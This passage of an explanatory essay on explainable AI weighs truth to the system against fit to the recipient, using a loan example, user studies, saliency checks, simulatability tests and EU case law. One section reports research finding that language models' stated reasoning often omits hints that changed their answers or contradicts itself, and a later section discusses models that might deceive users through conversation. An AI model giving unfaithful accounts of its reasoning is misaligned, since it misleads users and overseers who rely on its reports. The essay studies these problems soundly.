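A critic could also question whether everyday explanation is the right standard, because some human habits of explanation are biases. Mark Alicke found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a bad outcome if they think badly of that person. A definition that copied this habit would give an unpopular applicant a different explanation from a popular one with an identical application. Selecting which causes to mention can also conceal others. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves warned that an explainer could attribute a decision to an acceptable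 feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for a legally protected one.

Experts may also want scientific explanations. *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI* (2020) adopts James Overton's account, in which every scientific explanation links two items from five categories: data, entities, kinds, models and theories. An engineer looking for a fault might want to connect one output to a general model of how the system behaves, even if people wouldn't explain things that way in conversation.

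### Which mismatches are defects?

The lack of a truth requirement is a defect for every recipient. No purpose that the applicant, the loan officer or the auditor might have would justify falsely telling them that the applicant's debt was high. Halpern and Pearl's optional condition fixes this, and Jung and Nardelli's measure needs a similar restriction on what counts as a message.

An explanation is also defective if it doesn't state the comparison it makes, because the recipient can't tell which question it answers. The remedy is to state the comparison rather than use the same one for everyone, because the applicant and the auditor have good reasons to want different ones.

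Whether informative facts are more useful than causes depends on the task. Jung and Nardelli's measure is poorly suited to explaining a single refusal, but it would help a designer choose which fact to show staff who use a screen to predict decisions, if the screen has room for only one.

The formal definitions fail to select unusual causes mostly because explanations serve different purposes. A clerk who can give only one sentence of explanation should probably mention the missing guarantor. An auditor also needs the common causes, because a rule that harms many people may look normal at the bank that uses it.

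Auditors also ask questions that rarely come up in everyday conversation, and making the definition more like ordinary conversation wouldn't help answer them. Halpern and Pass give the example of a lender whose decisions depend on gender in two ways, through salary and through a belief that men are less reliable. Someone who accepts salary as a legitimate reason can hold perceived reliability fixed and examine only the effect that runs through salary. An auditor looking for discrimination could instead hold salary fixed to see whether the belief about reliability changes the decision.

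The absence of conversation is a defect in a service that gives explanations, but not necessarily in a definition, because the bank can let people ask follow-up questions whichever definition it uses. It is harder to say whether leaving out prior knowledge is a defect. The omission does no harm in a published audit, whose readers all know different things, and the loan officer loses only a few seconds reading what he already knows. It could hurt the applicant much more, because {L, N} does nothing to correct a belief that only debt matters.

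## What happens when explanations are tested on people?

Researchers have tested explanations by asking people for their opinions of them, by seeing whether people follow a system's advice, and by checking whether people can predict its outputs. Many studies rely on opinions alone, which don't show whether the recipient has learned anything. The refused applicant might find an explanation clear, trust it, and still be unable to predict what the model would decide if she found a guarantor.

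### Do different people want different explanations?

If explanation depends on the recipient, the same explanation should serve some people better than others. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students taking a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a boulder field and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots took the same actions but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary English, one announced each action ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable their explanations were.

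The robot that gave reasons was the overall favourite, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they ranked it. Its odds of being ranked higher were 5.5 times those of the announcing robot, and the announcing robot's odds were 2.66 times those of the robot with the numbers. The groups differed on these other two robots. People without AI training had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, and about half the students' odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher. The students also judged the robot with the numbers more intelligent than the announcing one.

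The numbers were estimates of each possible action's value. The robots always chose the action with the highest estimate, so the numbers were the only explanation that showed what determined their behaviour. But nobody had told the participants what the numbers meant or which action each one belonged to, so the students can't have learned much from them. Ehsan and colleagues concluded that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. The favourite explanation came from a separate program that produced the kind of reasons a person might give for the same actions. The rankings show that training affects which explanations people like, but not whether anyone understood the robots.

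In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A model gives the screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child is to be taken from home within two years. The researchers built a tool that offered several explanations of these scores and tried it with 13 screeners and with 12 data or social scientists who had never done the job. Participants read case descriptions with simulated data, decided whether to investigate, and reported which explanations had helped.

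| | Screeners (73 case analyses) | Non-experts (75 case analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful: each factor's contribution to this score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Helpful: trying out different facts | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Helpful: factors in past cases with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Helpful: overall importance of each factor | 0% | 0% |
| Used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" | 15.6% | 46.4% |

Despite their different expertise, both groups preferred the same explanation, a list of Shapley values. They differed much more in how far they relied on the model. One non-expert who had no idea what was going on in a case deferred to the score completely. However, the groups were small, and the non-experts used the tool first, after which the researchers revised it in response to their feedback. The study didn't measure whether any explanation led to better decisions.

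The screeners' model shows how an accurate explanation can fail to inform people. It is a linear regression, so it counts as intrinsically interpretable, but it was trained on 461 factors. Participants complained that the tool listed too many of them, and the researchers cut the default list to ten. The model also recorded a child's age both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no age groups, so an age group could contribute a lot while the number contributed nothing. This was true of the model but confusing to people who think of age as a single fact. The phrase "positive contribution" was also a problem, because a higher risk score is bad news to a screener, so the researchers wrote "risk factors" and "protective factors" instead.

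These changes adapt explanations to a profession. There is less evidence for adapting them to individual personalities. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) tested a system that flags inappropriate comments and explains why. Among the 149 participants, only age and openness to experience were related to how well people understood it. Ooge, Kato and Verbert found that explanations could increase adolescents' initial trust in a system that recommends learning material, but some adolescents considered explanations more important than others did.

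Neither result contradicts Halpern and Pearl's definition, which depends on what a recipient knows, not on her age or personality. None of these four studies tested that definition directly. To do so, researchers would have to find out what each person believes about a model, then give some people an explanation fitted to their own beliefs and others one fitted to someone else's.

### Does approval depend on an explanation's content?

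In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues reported an experiment with 120 people about to use a library's photocopier. A researcher asked each of them to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect with a nutrition app. They asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations, ten received empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten received explanations about calories,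 nutritional values and the system's certainty.

Trust ratings were similar for the empty and the informative explanations, and mostly lower when there was no explanation. Four people in each group that received explanations chose the salad, compared with nobody in the group that received none. Each group had only ten people, and Eiband and colleagues did not test these results statistically. The app had no working algorithm and the researchers simulated its recommendations, so even the informative explanations described calculations that never happened. The participants couldn't have known this, but it shows that a trust rating is no evidence that an explanation is true.

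People may pay more attention when a decision matters to them. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of … fake news warnings?* (2021) points out that Langer's empty reason stopped working when the stakes were higher, while the informative one still had an effect. Someone who needs a loan may therefore read an explanation more critically than someone choosing an imaginary lunch. The same paper describes an experiment by René Kizilcec on automated grading, in which explaining the procedure tended to increase trust but giving details of the calculation reduced it. A designer who wanted to maximise trust might then have a reason to leave out accurate information.

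People can also approve most of explanations that have no connection to the system's reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct and whether an explanation had helped them understand how it reached each one. They found reasoning traces, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, helpful only 56.5% of the time, less often than any other kind of explanation. They most often found it helpful to read arguments for the answer that were generated afterwards, independently of the system's reasoning. When these arguments were better at convincing people that an answer was right, people were worse at spotting wrong answers.

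Explanations that gave reasons both for and against the answer did better. Participants found them helpful 72.4% of the time and judged the answers most accurately in those cases. But according to the paper, accurate judgements don't prove that an explanation is good. An explanation that people find unhelpful makes them trust the AI less, so they reject more of its mistakes without learning anything about the AI.

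*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) reports that people tended to trust a language model's responses whatever kind of explanation came with them, but that false explanations reduced their trust when they could compare several responses. An applicant normally receives only one letter from the bank, so has nothing to compare it with.

### Images that survived a scrambled network

Experts can be misled too. A saliency map is meant to show which parts of a picture influenced an image classifier. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks right, but it would look equally right if the method had only traced the most prominent object.

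In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network learned, so maps that depend on it should change. Some did, including those based on plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output. But maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the researchers randomized the higher layers. The researchers pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no information about the network, produces similar pictures.

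The bank's equivalent would be a letter that always lists whatever looks worst on the application form. Applicants might find it convincing, but the letter would stay the same if the bank replaced its rule with a random one.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues later showed that the test itself has limits. Strong signals from the lower layers often remain influential after the layers above them are scrambled, so even a faithful map may change only partly. A method that fails the test therefore isn't necessarily useless. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps can easily get high scores.

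Even a map that depends on the network may not help the person looking at it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked people to assess image classifiers, some of which were defective. Participants relied mainly on the classifiers' labels and failed to identify the defective classifiers from the maps.

### Can the recipient predict what the system will do?

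Simulatability tests measure knowledge more directly. In a forward test, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In a counterfactual test, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts what the output would be if the input were changed.

An explanation can help with a forward test by revealing the answer. Someone who hears that "the model refused her because her income is low and she has no guarantor" can report that the model refused her, but they could do the same after hearing "the model refused her because it decided to refuse her." Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this problem leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They group cases by whether the output can be predicted from the explanation alone, measure how much the explanation helps in each group, and average the two results.

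New inputs avoid this form of leakage, but the result then depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. In the loan example, someone who knows the applicant's abductive explanation, {L, N}, can predict that the model would still refuse her if her debt were high, but not what it would do if she had a guarantor. Someone who knows the contrastive explanations, {L} and {N}, can predict that either a guarantor or a higher income would get her approved, but not what high debt would do. A test that changes only debt would therefore favour the abductive explanation, while a test that changes only income or the guarantor would favour the contrastive ones.

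In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal used forward and counterfactual tests to compare five explanation methods on text and tabular data. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict classifications of tabular data, and a method based on similar examples helped in counterfactual tests. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't predict which explanations helped.

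Another way to prevent leakage is to remove the explanations before the test. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the ages at which hypothetical people should claim Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money. After each of ten practice problems, everyone saw the best ages. A third of the participants also received an informative explanation, and another third an empty one. Everyone then did ten more problems without help.

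People who received informative explanations made smaller errors than those who received empty ones (p = 0.0025). Their errors were also smaller than those of the group without explanations, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.0733). They did earn significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. Participants were equally satisfied with the informative and the empty explanations, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed the difference. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves to reflect how a pension calculator works, so the experiment shows that people can learn from a good explanation, but not that an automatic method can produce one.

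### Building on what the recipient already knows

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, tested whether people who understand one prediction can use that knowledge to understand another. In their first experiment, 400 people learned about two related predictions, such as a patient's risks of diabetes and heart disease. For the first prediction, everyone saw a table of weights showing how much each fact about the patient raised or lowered the risk. For the second, some saw no explanation, some saw the first table again, and some saw a separate table. The rest saw the first table with the changes marked, such as age mattering 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes.

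In each of 20 trials, participants first estimated the result for a case with the weights hidden, so they couldn't read off the answer. Overall, people who had seen the changes marked made the most accurate estimates for the second prediction. They also best understood how the size of each weight differed between the two.

This kind of explanation resembles model reconciliation because it corrects a picture that the recipient already has. The experiment therefore comes closer than the others to testing a recipient-relative definition. But the marked table also repeated the original weights, so some of its advantage may come from containing more information than the separate one. The researchers also taught everyone the same starting picture instead of adapting explanations to what people already believed.

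Another limitation is that Wang and colleagues' main measure was how well participants predicted the simple linear model described in the tables, rather than the neural network it imitated. Someone could therefore score well by learning the linear model's mistakes. The study shows that people learned the explanation, but gives less evidence that they learned about the network.

A second experiment, with 222 people, involved models with different inputs. For example, one used body mass index and blood pressure where the other used weight and height. The explanation included a grid of numbers for converting between the two sets. In the health version of the experiment, this explanation had no clear advantage over a separate table. In a preliminary study, a public administration student and a nursing student didn't understand the grid at all. Participants' ratings of helpfulness and ease of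 use didn't differ significantly between the types of explanation, even where their predictions did. Wang and colleagues caution that participants needed to be comfortable with numbers and received bonuses for accuracy, so the explanations may work less well in ordinary use.

### When a language model stands in for the recipient

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the Shapley values for each forecast into prose. The same two models then acted as judges and estimated how far off each forecast was, choosing from four ranges.

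The judges were right 41.7% of the time with the Shapley values and figures on the forecasting model's past performance, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the prose. The prose repeats those figures, so it had little to add, and the researchers didn't test it without them because it would have revealed them to the judges. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.47 to 1.48, so the results are also compatible with a moderate benefit or harm. Lukassen and colleagues call this a test of forward simulatability, but the judges already knew the forecast and had to estimate its error, which is useful but different from predicting the model's output.

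In another of their experiments, the forecasting model received inputs unlike those in its training data. The explanations seemed to make the judges less likely to notice that its forecasts were unreliable. This would be worrying if it also happened with people, but the study doesn't show whether it does.

### Do language models' accounts of themselves help?

A language model can also explain its own answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues described a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. Someone who reads this will expect the model to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though it was right about eagles. The researchers found that explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often created such false expectations, and that the more plausible explanations were no more accurate.

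Explanations have done better in more recent tests. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 altered questions about subjects such as health, business and ethics. A second language model predicted each model's answers, with and without seeing the tested model's explanation of its answer to the original question. The explanations improved these predictions by 11% to 37% on a scale that accounts for the room for improvement. They also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests the explanations contained information about the model itself and not only about the question. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were seriously misleading, and no people took part in the predictions.

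Other studies measure what these accounts leave out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

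The rate depends heavily on the model and the test. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans used a different set of cues and found that R1 acknowledged their influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without special training in reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, tested models without planted hints, using pairs of questions such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a reasonable-sounding argument each time. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. All these models are now more than a year old.

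An explanation can help people predict a model and still omit something that influenced its answer. In the loan case, "her income is low" would help someone predict who else the model might refuse, because it refuses three quarters of applicants with low incomes and only half of the others. But the explanation omits that she had no guarantor, and with one she would have been approved. Similarly, a model's account of how it weighs symptoms may help a doctor predict its next diagnosis but leave out that a remark in the prompt decided the current one. Testing whether an explanation helps people predict the model suits someone who wants to use it, but an auditor looking for improper influences needs to test whether the explanation leaves any out.

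### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People have also learned from a system without any explanation in words. The program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its internal activations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

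Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's choices in those positions, they tried new ones that illustrated the same concepts, and all four did better. With only four players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice at this sort of puzzle.

The study transferred chess knowledge from AlphaZero to the players. The correct answer to each puzzle was the move AlphaZero preferred, so the players also became better at predicting the program, which is what a simulatability test measures. But they could do this by understanding the positions, without learning anything about how AlphaZero evaluates them.

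The result is also relevant to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a capable network. Very strong players seem able to learn at least some of the concepts that AlphaZero developed without human examples. But the researchers had selected concepts for being teachable, so the result provides little evidence about the ones they discarded. It also doesn't show that an ordinary player could learn the selected concepts.

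### What the experiments count against

Defining an explanation as anything that satisfies its recipient would include the empty sentences in the nutrition app. Approval is also a poor practical test, because people gave similar ratings to explanations that taught them different amounts. This finding supports Herman's warning that user ratings can reward the wrong methods, but it doesn't count against definitions that depend on what recipients know rather than what they like.

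The experiments also give reason to doubt that a faithful explanation will inform whoever receives it. The robots' unlabelled numbers came directly from the process that chose their actions, and the screeners' 461 factors were part of the model itself, yet neither was much use to people in that form. A defender of system-only definitions can reply, as Lewis might have, that these were still explanations, even though the recipients couldn't absorb them. No experiment could refute this reply, because it is about what to call an explanation. But anyone who accepts it still needs a separate test of whether the recipient has learned anything.

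It is unclear how far these results apply to real decisions. Most participants judged imaginary robots, lunches or patients, and none was contesting a decision about their own life. Learning was tested soon after participants saw the explanations, so the results don't show what people remember a month later. People can also predict a decision correctly because of a mistaken belief, such as the applicant's belief that the bank counts her debt as high. A test won't reveal that mistake unless it includes a question about what a guarantor would change.

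## Can one definition require both truth to the system and fit to the recipient?

A bank could falsely tell the refused applicant that her debt was too high, and she would understand. It could also truthfully tell her that the value of L ∧ N was 1, which would mean nothing to her. To exclude both answers, a definition has to require both truth to the system and fit to the recipient. Several definitions require both, but they disagree about whether an answer that fails one requirement is a bad explanation or no explanation at all. They also differ in how far someone could check one requirement without the other.

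### Explainable information and the act of explaining

In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) distinguish explainable information from the act of explaining. Explainable information is anything someone could use to explain a thing, and it is the same for every reader. They follow Achinstein in understanding explaining as using that information to answer a particular person's questions. The same facts about the loan model could therefore support one explanation for the applicant and another for the loan officer.

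Sovrano and Vitali measure only the information. Their Degree of Explainability, or DoX, estimates how well a text answers simple questions, such as what, why, how and when, about each aspect of the explanandum. Software breaks the text into short clauses, called details, and a language model scores how pertinent each detail is to each question. The software drops duplicates and details with very low scores, adds up the rest and averages the totals:

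average DoX = 1/(|Q| × |A|) × Σ p(d, q, a).

Here Q is the set of questions, A is the set of aspects, and p is the pertinence of detail d to question q about aspect a. In one example, the aspects are six terms related to heart disease. A sentence saying that angina occurs when part of the heart gets too little oxygen scores 0.29. It scores highest on questions about causes and effects, and 0 on "who" and "when" questions. A sentence about a researcher's newly accepted article scores 0 overall.

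One test of DoX used a credit approval system, in which a neural network predicts whether customers will repay and another program lists what would have to change for a different result. Removing this list reduced the average DoX from 1.52 to 0.46. In a second test, with aspects taken from a quiz, adding 58 web pages raised the average from 1.19 to 18.75. When 103 people took the quiz, those with access to the pages did better on questions that couldn't be answered from the original screen (p = 0.007).

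This is weak evidence that DoX measures explanation of an AI system, because the extra pages contained the missing answers. Fifty of the 58 pages came from a consumer credit website, and the quiz included questions such as what a credit inquiry is. People could score higher by learning about credit in general, without learning more about the network.

DoX leaves both truth and fit to be checked separately. Sovrano and Vitali assume that the text is correct and recommend using other measures to check it, so a text that gave the applicant's debt as the reason could score as well as one that gave the real reasons. DoX also ignores presentation, so a document of more than 50 printed pages scores the same as an interactive guide to the same material. Sovrano and Vitali accept that different people need different questions answered, but they weight all questions equally because they think this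 is probably the only objective solution.

### Where two recent definitions put accuracy

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. This definition doesn't require accuracy, so "The model refuses people only for high debt" would count as an explanation of the loan model whether or not it is true. The paper requires accuracy in its definition of an explainable model, which must have at least one explanation that is accurate, is understandable to its audience and achieves its purpose.

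The paper later describes an explanation as a hypothesis about what a part of a model does, together with evidence that the hypothesis is accurate. This stricter description would exclude the false account of the loan model, and it suggests a practical way to meet both requirements. The hypothesis for the applicant could be that a guarantor would have got her approved, and the evidence would be the row of the table for someone with low debt, a low income and a guarantor. She can act on the hypothesis without reading the table, which an auditor can still check in full.

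By this standard, a list of Shapley values isn't an explanation, because it contains no claim about how the model behaves. The applicant's score of −5/24 for debt could support a claim about how she compares with the average, but somebody has to state that claim.

Checking accuracy still depends partly on the audience. The paper calls a claim verifiable if there is a method for determining its accuracy that the intended audience accepts as adequate. An auditor might insist on running the model, while the applicant might accept a letter from a regulator. Their standards affect what counts as verification, but not whether a guarantor would have got the applicant approved.

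*In Terms of Explainability*, published in August 2026, gives two versions of its definition. The first defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of the thing being explained, in a context and with a goal. That person represents a target group, such as consumers or maintenance workers. This version doesn't require the information to be accurate. The revised version requires it to be "provably correct" and to contribute measurably to understanding. The paper acknowledges that something can be an explanation without meeting these added requirements, but recommends them because explanations based on false information are undesirable.

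Proof is a demanding standard. Anyone can check a claim about the loan model against eight rows, but nobody can currently compute the logical guarantees described earlier for the largest neural networks. The paper says that complete correctness is a problem for models of a system's context. The requirement about recipients may also be too weak for the applicant, because an explanation could help a typical member of her group but fail to correct an unusual mistake of her own.

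### Choosing among true statements

These proposals suggest a general form: among the true statements about the system, choose the one that most improves what this recipient can correctly infer. To make this precise, let T be the set of true statements that are short enough for the recipient, and let Q be a list of questions that matter to her. The best explanation is the statement e in T that maximises

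Σ w_q [c(q, after e) − c(q, before e)],

where the sum covers every question q in Q. The weight w_q is the importance of the question, and c is 1 if she would answer it correctly and 0 otherwise.

Like Lewis's theory, this form selects from a body of facts that doesn't depend on the recipient. It also resembles Herman's proposal to build a faithful explanation and then adapt it, but this form requires the adapted explanation to remain true, though it may leave things out.

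Suppose the applicant believes that only high debt leads to refusal and that the bank counts her debt as high. She wants to know whether a guarantor alone, a higher income alone or a lower debt alone would have got her approved. She would answer no, no and yes, and all three answers are wrong. The loan officer knows what is on her form and that the model refused her, but he doesn't know the rule. He wants to know how the model treats each of the eight kinds of applicant, but at first he knows only how it treats her kind.

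The next table shows how many answers each of them can work out from a statement, assuming the applicant gives up any belief the statement contradicts.

| True statement | Applicant: correct answers out of 3 | Loan officer: kinds of applicant out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Her income is low and she has no guarantor. | 0 | 1 |
| The bank didn't count her debt as high. | 1 | 1 |
| Either a guarantor or a higher income would have been enough. | 2 | 3 |
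| The model refuses people with high debt, and people with both a low income and no guarantor. | 1 | 8 |
| The rule in the previous row, and the bank didn't count her debt as high. | 3 | 8 |

If there is room for only one of the first four statements, the applicant should hear what would have been enough and the officer should hear the rule. The rule determines every output of the model, but the applicant would still get two answers wrong after hearing it, because she would still think the bank counts her debt as high. The longer statement in the last row is best for both, so the choice depends on the recipient only because length is limited.

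An auditor could confirm that all five statements are true without knowing anything about the applicant or the officer. But filling in the other two columns requires knowing the model, because an inference is correct only if it agrees with what the model does. Fit in this sense therefore can't be checked without truth. For the same reason, the recipient's approval isn't enough, as the experiments with empty explanations showed. An applicant may like what she hears and still give three wrong answers.

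Taken literally, the general form is too strict a definition, because it excludes any true statement slightly less helpful than the best one. It works better as a ranking, where any true statement that improves the recipient's answers would count as an explanation, and the one that improves them most would be the best.

### Simplifications that are strictly false

Engineers and teachers often use simplifications that aren't strictly true. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) defend this practice for some purposes. If a service robot surprises its user, they think it may be better to give her an explanation she will understand or accept than the true one, as long as it plausibly accounts for what she is likely to see. But investigating a failure or checking legal compliance requires the real reason. They also warn that a user may be unable to tell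 which kind of explanation she has received.

The shortened rule "refuse if debt is high, otherwise approve" is this kind of simplification, and an officer whose clients nearly all have guarantors would rarely notice its one exception. The general form excludes the rule as a claim about the model, but allows the true statement that it gives the right answer for seven kinds out of eight. Stating the error makes the explanation longer, and the officer may remember the rule but forget the exception.

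A simplification with a stated error may be the only true statement about a large neural network that anyone could use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see little use in a complete record of a network's calculation, and so do Sheh and Monteath, who describe explanations drawn from the real process as true "to a particular level of abstraction". A definition that requires truth therefore has to specify that level, or only complete records will satisfy it.

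Some false simplifications are easy to replace with true statements. "You need a guarantor" is false because a higher income would also have been enough, but "a guarantor would have been enough" is true and leads the applicant to do the same thing. Other false simplifications do harm even when they make the decision predictable. If the bank says it refuses everyone with a low income, the applicant can see why it refused her, but she will also conclude that finding a guarantor is pointless.

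### True statements that mislead

"Your income is low" is true, and the applicant's income did contribute to the refusal. But if she hears nothing else, she may assume that income was the only reason and that a guarantor wouldn't have helped. *GFGE* calls the bank's part "sense-giving" and the applicant's part "sense-reading". The bank can succeed at its part without the applicant succeeding at hers, so someone has to check separately what she understood.

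*GFGE* also proposes recording the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each claim in an explanation. An auditor could use this record to see that the bank knew the guarantor mattered and didn't mention it, but the record wouldn't correct the applicant's mistake.

Under the general form, "your income is low" scores poorly only if the list of questions includes the one about a guarantor. A bank that wrote its own list could leave that question out. If its model used a protected characteristic, the bank could ask only about income and debt, and its customers might answer every question correctly without learning about the discrimination. The list therefore has to be public, like the reference applicant for a Shapley value, and there is a good case for letting a regulator write it.

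The weight given to each mistake matters too. A statement might correct two minor mistakes and create a serious new one. If all mistakes had equal weight, this would count as an improvement, even if the new mistake led the applicant to give up on a loan she could have had.

### Recipients who lack the concepts

An applicant who doesn't know what a guarantor is will learn nothing from hearing that she needed one until the clerk explains the word. Its meaning is a fact about lending, not about the model, so the general form has to allow background facts too. Sovrano and Vitali's credit system could show a customer that she had too many credit inquiries, but not what an inquiry was or which kinds counted against her. The web pages may have taught people little about the network, but a customer who didn't know these facts couldn't have used the system's output.

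Sometimes there is no suitable concept to teach. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* considers a linear regression with 10,000 inputs. The statement "All 10,000 inputs are added together, each with its own weight" is true, but most people learn little more from it than that the model is linear. An explainer might sort the inputs into meaningful groups, such as medicines and laboratory results. The paper does this for PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model used in New Zealand primary care, by sorting its 12 inputs into four clinical groups. However, arbitrary inputs may not form such groups.

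A model may also have concepts that people don't yet share. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, describe work that names one of a language model's own concepts by adding a new word to the model's vocabulary. The word might stand for what the model treats as a good answer, which may differ from what people mean by one. People can then use the word with the model. Kim and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard for them to do alone. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk to chess players, find out what each one understood and choose puzzles to match.

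### A language model that keeps track of its user

Kim and colleagues call their broader proposal agentic interpretability. A language model would help users understand it through conversation, while tracking what they knew and misunderstood. It would also act unprompted, for example by offering a clarification that nobody had requested. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model's internals.

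If the bank used such a model to assess loans, the model could ask the applicant why she thought it had refused her. Her answer would show that she blamed her debt, and the model could correct that belief before mentioning a guarantor. The conversation would supply the information about the recipient that most formal definitions assume is already available.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour, so they think inspective methods may be better where the stakes are high. Their approach also needs a cooperative model and may not suit one that deceives its users. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced language models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted researchers to develop the method while that was still true. They also note that a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

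Evaluation is difficult because the user's replies are part of the method, a problem Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two applicants with identical forms could have quite different conversations, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. Language models could play the user in some tests, but researchers would still have to find out whether real users got better at a task, such as finding faults in a model. A conversation also leaves no single document for others to examine, so Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a summary at the end.

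*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) repeats the concern about reproducibility and adds one about truth. A language model can give a fluent account that doesn't reflect the computation behind its output, and producing the explanation may introduce further errors. This is the main weakness of the proposal as a way of combining the two requirements. The conversation is supposed to improve the user's picture of the model, but nothing in it ensures that the picture is accurate. A system with the information that the applicant blames her debt could use it to correct her, or to give her a false account that she is likely to accept.

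Kim and colleagues suggest one way to check, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would change a model's internal parts while it explained the effects, then compare its explanations with the changes they had made. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with those changes. Kim and colleagues present this as a hypothetical example and report no experiments on it.

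### How official texts combine the two

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists truth and fit as separate principles. NIST (2021) proposed four for explainable AI:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs and processes. |
| Meaningful | Individual users can understand its explanations. |
| Explanation accuracy | Its explanations correctly reflect how it produced the output. |
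| Knowledge limits | It operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output. |

NIST treats "explanation" as a separate principle, so a system can satisfy it with reasons that are inaccurate or that nobody understands. NIST's approach is therefore close to the first definition in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, with truth and fit as further requirements. In an earlier draft, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) wrote that different users need different types of explanation. They also assessed how well explanations given by people meet the same four principles.

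European case law connects the two requirements more closely. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. A second court, in Vienna, then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the law required.

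The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Whether the person can understand an explanation depends partly on who they are, but the explanation must also be true for them to challenge the decision effectively. If the bank wrongly blamed the loan applicant's debt for her refusal, she couldn't challenge it effectively, because she would be disputing something that played no part in the decision. The judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), also lists verifying the accuracy of the information among its subjects.

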